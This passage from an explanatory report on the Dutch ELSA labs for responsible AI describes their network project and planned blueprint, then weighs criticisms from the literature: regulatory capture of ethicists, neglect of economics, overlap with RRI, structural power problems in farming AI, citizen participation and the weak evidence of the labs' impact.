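The workshops brought several groups together, whereas the final scan normally involves only the developer and an expert. This makes the scan quicker, but the team acknowledges that a developer cannot fully answer questions about bias, human rights or power asymmetries, and leaves these for a later meeting with all four groups. The scan therefore covers the practical half of the method and leaves most of the dialogue about power to the lab. The team also tested only parts of an earlier version. It expects the scan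 to suit all branches of farming and food, but two workshops are limited evidence for such a broad claim. Several Dutch and European projects have begun to use the scan and could supply better evidence.

### The network project and its blueprint

Each lab develops its own tools, and the network project is meant to find out which of them work elsewhere. The project started on 1 January 2023 with funding for six years. Mirjam Plantinga of the Northern Netherlands lab leads it with Astrid Boeijen and Maurice Groten of the Brightlands AI Hub, an alliance of companies, research centres and public bodies in the province of Limburg. The consortium also includes researchers from the other four labs that won grants in NWO's first round.

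The project's main planned product is a blueprint, which Wageningen University & Research's *Generating impact with ELSA labs* describes as a set of guiding principles on collaboration, methods, impact and sustainability. As Plantinga explained in an interview with the Netherlands AI Coalition, the project examines what makes partnerships succeed, especially those that include the general public. It also compares the labs' methods for studying ethical, legal and social aspects, and looks at what artists or psychologists add when a lab involves them. The project further examines whether the labs have their intended impact. "Sustainability" here means how the labs can grow into lasting centres of expertise.

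The project has published some of the material for a blueprint but does not appear to have published a finished one. Researchers from the labs compared their methods at a conference in Wageningen in June 2024, and that year's magazine presented the results lab by lab. The title of its concluding article, "No one-size-fits-all approach", suggests that the blueprint will offer broad principles more than a fixed procedure. The next issue, Plantinga, Aarts and colleagues' *ELSA Labs Magazine 3* (2025), was about collaboration. Every lab gave space to at least one of its partners, and the editors interviewed a citizen representative about involving citizens in research. Neither magazine focused on impact or the labs' long-term survival, which the project has until the end of 2028 to address.

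## Objections to ELSA labs and the evidence so far

Some of the most detailed criticism of ELSA labs comes from people who work in them. Ryan and Blok, who questioned in 2023 why the Dutch coalition had revived ELSA, were both at Wageningen University, which lists Blok as one of two leaders of the food lab's NWO project. They know the labs well, but they also have a stake in the approach. The older objections come from genetics and were made by people with no connection to the Dutch scheme.

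### Influence or legitimacy

An ethicist who works beside engineers can influence a design early, but may also start to share the engineers' assumptions. ELSA research has always depended on this closeness. In 2009, Zwart and Nelis listed proximity as the first of the approach's four features, meaning that ELSA researchers work inside the scientific programme they study. The others were anticipating problems early, interacting with stakeholders and the public, and combining disciplines. Ryan and Blok find the same four features in the Dutch coalition's plans.

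Critics suspected that the closeness between ELSA researchers and scientists mainly helped the scientists. Forsberg (2015), in *ELSA and RRI*, reports the charge that ELSA funding was "a PR move" that kept ELSA researchers busy and "critical societal groups at bay" but had no effect on the technology. Forsberg saw a related danger in Norway, where two large biotechnology and nanotechnology programmes spent 2 to 5 per cent of their money on ELSA research. According to *Institutionalising ELSA in the moment of breakdown?*, the people who ran such programmes might treat this research as a tool for innovation projects, which would make it harder for ELSA researchers to set their own questions.

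The best evidence for the charge concerns pharmacogenetics, the use of genetic tests to develop and prescribe drugs. In *Bioethics and the reinforcement of socio-technical expectations*, Hedgecoe reviewed 52 articles on its ethics, 38 of them written or co-written by bioethicists. The bioethicists tended to accept scientists' predictions about the technology and to discuss only the ethical issues scientists had already raised. One wrote that attention to consent and privacy was essential for the "smooth assimilation" of the tests into medical practice, without asking whether doctors should adopt them.

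Hedgecoe describes this as an intellectual form of "regulatory capture", the process by which regulators come to share the goals of those they regulate. Funding did not seem to explain it, because the bioethicists' money came from various sources. If that is right, public funding alone would not protect an ELSA lab from such capture. However, the study covers only one technology, and Hedgecoe judged the depth of each discussion by impression. Still, twenty of the bioethicists' articles contained an argument or a recommendation.

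The American genetics programme also limited the criticism it would fund. *We have never been ELSI researchers* (Myskja, Nydal and Myhr, 2014) cites Juengst's observation that the programme's aims ruled out funding research that questioned the Human Genome Project as such. Juengst added that anyone could still do such research with other money. The programme also gave some critics a hearing, and an early book from it, *The Code of Codes*, included chapters by three outsiders. This is a fair defence if someone is willing to pay for the outside criticism.

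The Dutch labs face a similar limit. The National Growth Fund exists to promote economic growth, and in NWO's second round at least half of the labs had to take up questions from companies. A company is more likely to ask how to make its recruitment software fair than whether software should select job applicants at all, and a lab that insisted on the second question might lose a partner. This is a reason for concern, but it is not evidence that any lab has held back.

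Ryan and Blok (2025), in *What's Economics Got to Do with It?*, are more concerned that ELSA researchers ignore economics. Of the 16 suitable articles on ELSA they found from 1994 to 2024, ten did not mention economic matters, three touched on them indirectly, and three argued that ELSA should include them. Ryan and Blok propose including economics in all four features of the approach. Researchers would work more closely with the business side of a project, try to anticipate costs and job losses along with other effects, involve companies in the discussions, and perhaps add an economist to the team. Adding an economist seems a modest request for labs with about twenty researchers each.

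Their main example is Zillow, an American property company that used AI to price the homes it bought and resold. The models wrongly predicted the market, and Zillow overpaid for homes, lost 10 billion dollars in market value and laid off a quarter of its staff. Ryan and Blok think that an early ELSA study might have revealed the danger by requiring more transparent models, and that a warning about money would have been more persuasive to the company than one about ethics alone.

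They are probably right, but this is an easy case, because the company's interests and the public's coincided. Ryan and Blok list harder cases themselves, such as a social media platform that keeps a divisive algorithm because it is profitable, or a company that sells customers' data illegally because the profits exceed the likely fine. Economic analysis explains this behaviour well but gives the company no reason to stop. To give it one, a lab would need help from a regulator, or from a partner with the power to refuse.

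Ryan and Blok do not want economics to become a fourth pillar beside ethics, law and society. They argue that ELSA exists to draw attention to things that researchers and companies neglect, and nobody neglects the economics of AI. They are not convinced, however, that economics would dilute or dominate ELSA. They also warn of "ELSA-washing", in which a company advertises its products as "ELSA-proof" but carries on as before. To guard against this, they suggest red lines and a check that companies adopt the recommendations, neither of which the coalition's seven criteria require.

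### Is this RRI under an older name?

Ryan and Blok complained in 2023 that the plans for the labs made no reference to the literature on Responsible Research and Innovation (RRI). They expected extra bureaucracy and spending, and too many frameworks for researchers to apply. Their worry was reasonable because RRI scholars had already studied how companies, officials, researchers and citizens can work together and why they often clash, which is what people running a lab based on the quadruple helix most need to know.

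Several scholars doubt that ELSA and RRI differ much. Ryan and Blok point out that Zwart and colleagues found many of RRI's main aims already present in ELSA, such as dialogue with the public and early assessment of new technologies. Forsberg summarises Myskja, Nydal and Myhr as arguing that ELSA researchers had already worked for years in the ways funders were now requesting, so ELSA did not need to be replaced.

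Ryan and Blok found differences when they compared Zwart and Nelis's account of ELSA with a well-known 2013 article on RRI by Stilgoe, Owen and Macnaghten. ELSA researchers mostly looked for harms to prevent in publicly funded projects, and they worked closely with natural scientists. RRI researchers also asked what good an innovation should do, and later involved companies, but they were vague about ethics and were less successful at getting scientists and engineers to take part. Ryan and Blok acknowledge that two texts cannot represent two whole fields. The comparison also applies more to the ELSA of the 1990s than to the Dutch labs, which are closer to RRI in that they are supposed to include companies and look for better designs.

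Some RRI researchers criticise "solutionism", which means treating a technology as responsible because it serves a good cause such as sustainability, whatever the people affected think of it. They prefer negotiation between groups whose values conflict. Ryan and Blok think ELSA researchers risk solutionism when they assess an application without looking at how others decided to develop it. Ryan and Blok therefore propose that, before the design cycles start, a lab ask all four groups which social goals the technology should serve.

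The Wageningen team later built RRI into its own model, which partly answers the complaint about duplication. The European Union's current research programme, Horizon Europe, also no longer has the separate funding line for science and society that was once a major source of money for RRI research. The Dutch coalition's choice of the older name, ELSA, therefore now seems less odd.

What ELSA researchers do differently is still not settled. Wang, Ryan and Blok asked, "What exactly constitutes the ELSA methodology?" in *How can Ethical, Legal, and Social Aspects (ELSA) approaches operationalise Responsible AI?*, a 4TU.Ethics and Technology call for articles with a September 2026 deadline. They also asked how the methodology differs from RRI and value-sensitive design. These are basic questions to ask more than four years after NWO awarded the first lab grants.

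### Single applications and the power of large firms

Suppose a company trains software that advises farmers on crops, and most of its data come from large farms. The software may then recommend large-scale methods, such as growing a single crop, to smallholders who farm differently, even if nobody intends this. Ryan, de Roo and colleagues (2024), in *AI through the looking glass*, call such problems structural because they arise from large social processes that no identifiable person or organisation directs. They think ELSA researchers can easily miss these problems because the researchers work on case studies and look for things a designer can change.

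The team explored the issue with 32 people at a conference on ELSA and AI in farming and food, held in the Netherlands in November 2023. Participants chose among four one-hour workshops, one each on ethical, legal, social and environmental problems. The social workshop was the most popular and filled all 15 places. All four groups of the quadruple helix took part, but academics were overrepresented. Participants wrote down structural problems and possible solutions individually, then discussed them. The researchers coded the answers by the level of society concerned, the values at stake and the domain, such as law or economics.

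Participants named many problems with AI in farming, although 56 per cent viewed it positively and only 9 per cent negatively. Economic problems came up most, with 35 of the 105 codes. Participants feared that large technology companies, agribusinesses and retailers would use farmers' data to gain power over them. They also thought that small farms might be unable to afford AI, and that farmers who came to depend on it might be unable to go back. Their proposed remedies included higher taxes on large technology firms, breaking those firms up, common technical standards, open-source software and a stronger role for farmers' cooperatives. A lab could help with standards or software but has no power to tax companies or break them up.

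The study is weaker as evidence that ELSA labs overlook structural problems. The organisers opened each workshop with a presentation on structural challenges and then asked for examples, so they were bound to get some. The answers show which problems the participants saw and who they thought should act, but not how often such problems come up, or are overlooked, when a lab works on a real product. Since the workshops were part of an ELSA conference, they also suggest that ELSA researchers can discuss power when they set out to.

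Technology accounted for only 14 of the codes for problems but 34 of the 119 codes for solutions, more than any other domain. Many participants proposed technical fixes even though they had just heard a talk about problems that go beyond individual designers. Bringing the four groups together is evidently not enough to prevent solutionism.

Wang and Blok answer the structural objection with the three-level method in *Elsa labs as method to study AI-based systems*, which they present as an advance on approaches such as ethics by design. This is a good answer for studying structural problems, but changing them is much harder. Ryan and colleagues conclude that changing them requires action by many bodies at several levels, which would give a lab a useful but limited role. For example, a lab that found farmers could not refuse a supplier's terms could take the evidence to a cooperative that bargains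 for them or to the competition authority.

### Are citizens equal partners?

Ryan and Blok argue that the public should have a say in ELSA research because citizens fund much of the science through their taxes and have to live with the results. But it is harder for citizens to take part as equals. The editors of the coalition's position paper had already warned of self-selection and of many people's limited knowledge of AI. Involving companies adds another difficulty. Ryan and Blok accept that firms cannot be fully open in front of competitors, but citizens can hardly share responsibility for a system if its makers will not explain how it works.

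The Defence lab's published list of partners includes no citizens' group. Instead, the lab uses a yearly survey to follow public opinion. A survey can reach people who would never come to a workshop, and a well-drawn sample reduces self-selection. However, respondents can only answer the researchers' questions. They do not see a design or discuss it with the engineers, and they cannot stop it. Secrecy may make closer involvement difficult in military projects, but a survey falls well short of the equal responsibility that the coalition's criteria require.

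The Poverty and Debt lab includes people who have experienced poverty, which is a good response to the worry about expertise. Someone who has been in debt may know why people stop opening letters from creditors, for example, and this could matter a great deal for a system that treats silence as unwillingness to pay. Representation is harder to achieve, because a few participants cannot speak for everyone in debt, and people who rely on a public body for help may hesitate to criticise it in a meeting.

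*Navigating many voices* calls the lab's experimental method, ELSA-by-design, "pragmatist" and contrasts it with guidelines that prescribe universal principles. Such principles are vague enough for organisations to interpret them in ways that allow "ethics-washing". But the article concedes that ELSA, RRI and value-sensitive design, which pay more attention to context, have had limited uptake. Supporters of the labs often complain that developers cannot use abstract principles, but few developers seem to have adopted the alternatives either.

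### Evidence of effect

These disputes would be easier to settle with evidence from AI systems before and after a lab had worked on them. Ryan and Blok's two papers analyse concepts and the workshop study records opinions, so none of them provides this evidence. The dairy workshop in Wageningen comes closer because a developer there took up the idea of advising farmers when not to use antibiotics, but cows and consumers will benefit only if the company builds the feature and farmers follow the advice. 4TU.Ethics and Technology has called for articles with case studies of how ELSA can "inform real-world redesign or policymaking", which suggests that researchers also want more such evidence.

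Who collects the evidence matters, because the labs' own researchers wrote much of the literature about them. Outside advisers to the Growth Fund recommended more money for the labs in 2024, but they were commenting on plans. The network project will study the labs' impact, but the labs' own researchers help to run it. A convincing evaluation would need an outsider to record a system's design before the lab began, trace each later change to its cause, and check whether the changes survived the end of the grant. Comparing the results with those of similar projects that had no lab would also help, because an ordinary ethics review or a new law might have led to the same changes.

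The Netherlands' first place in the Global Index on Responsible AI is no substitute for such an evaluation. The index ranks whole countries, and a country can do well because of its laws, its regulators or the work of many other organisations, so the ranking doesn't show how much the labs contributed. The influence may also run the other way, since a country that already takes responsible AI seriously is more likely to fund ELSA labs. Nor can a national score show whether farmers get better advice on sick cows or whether neighbourhood cameras have become fairer to residents.
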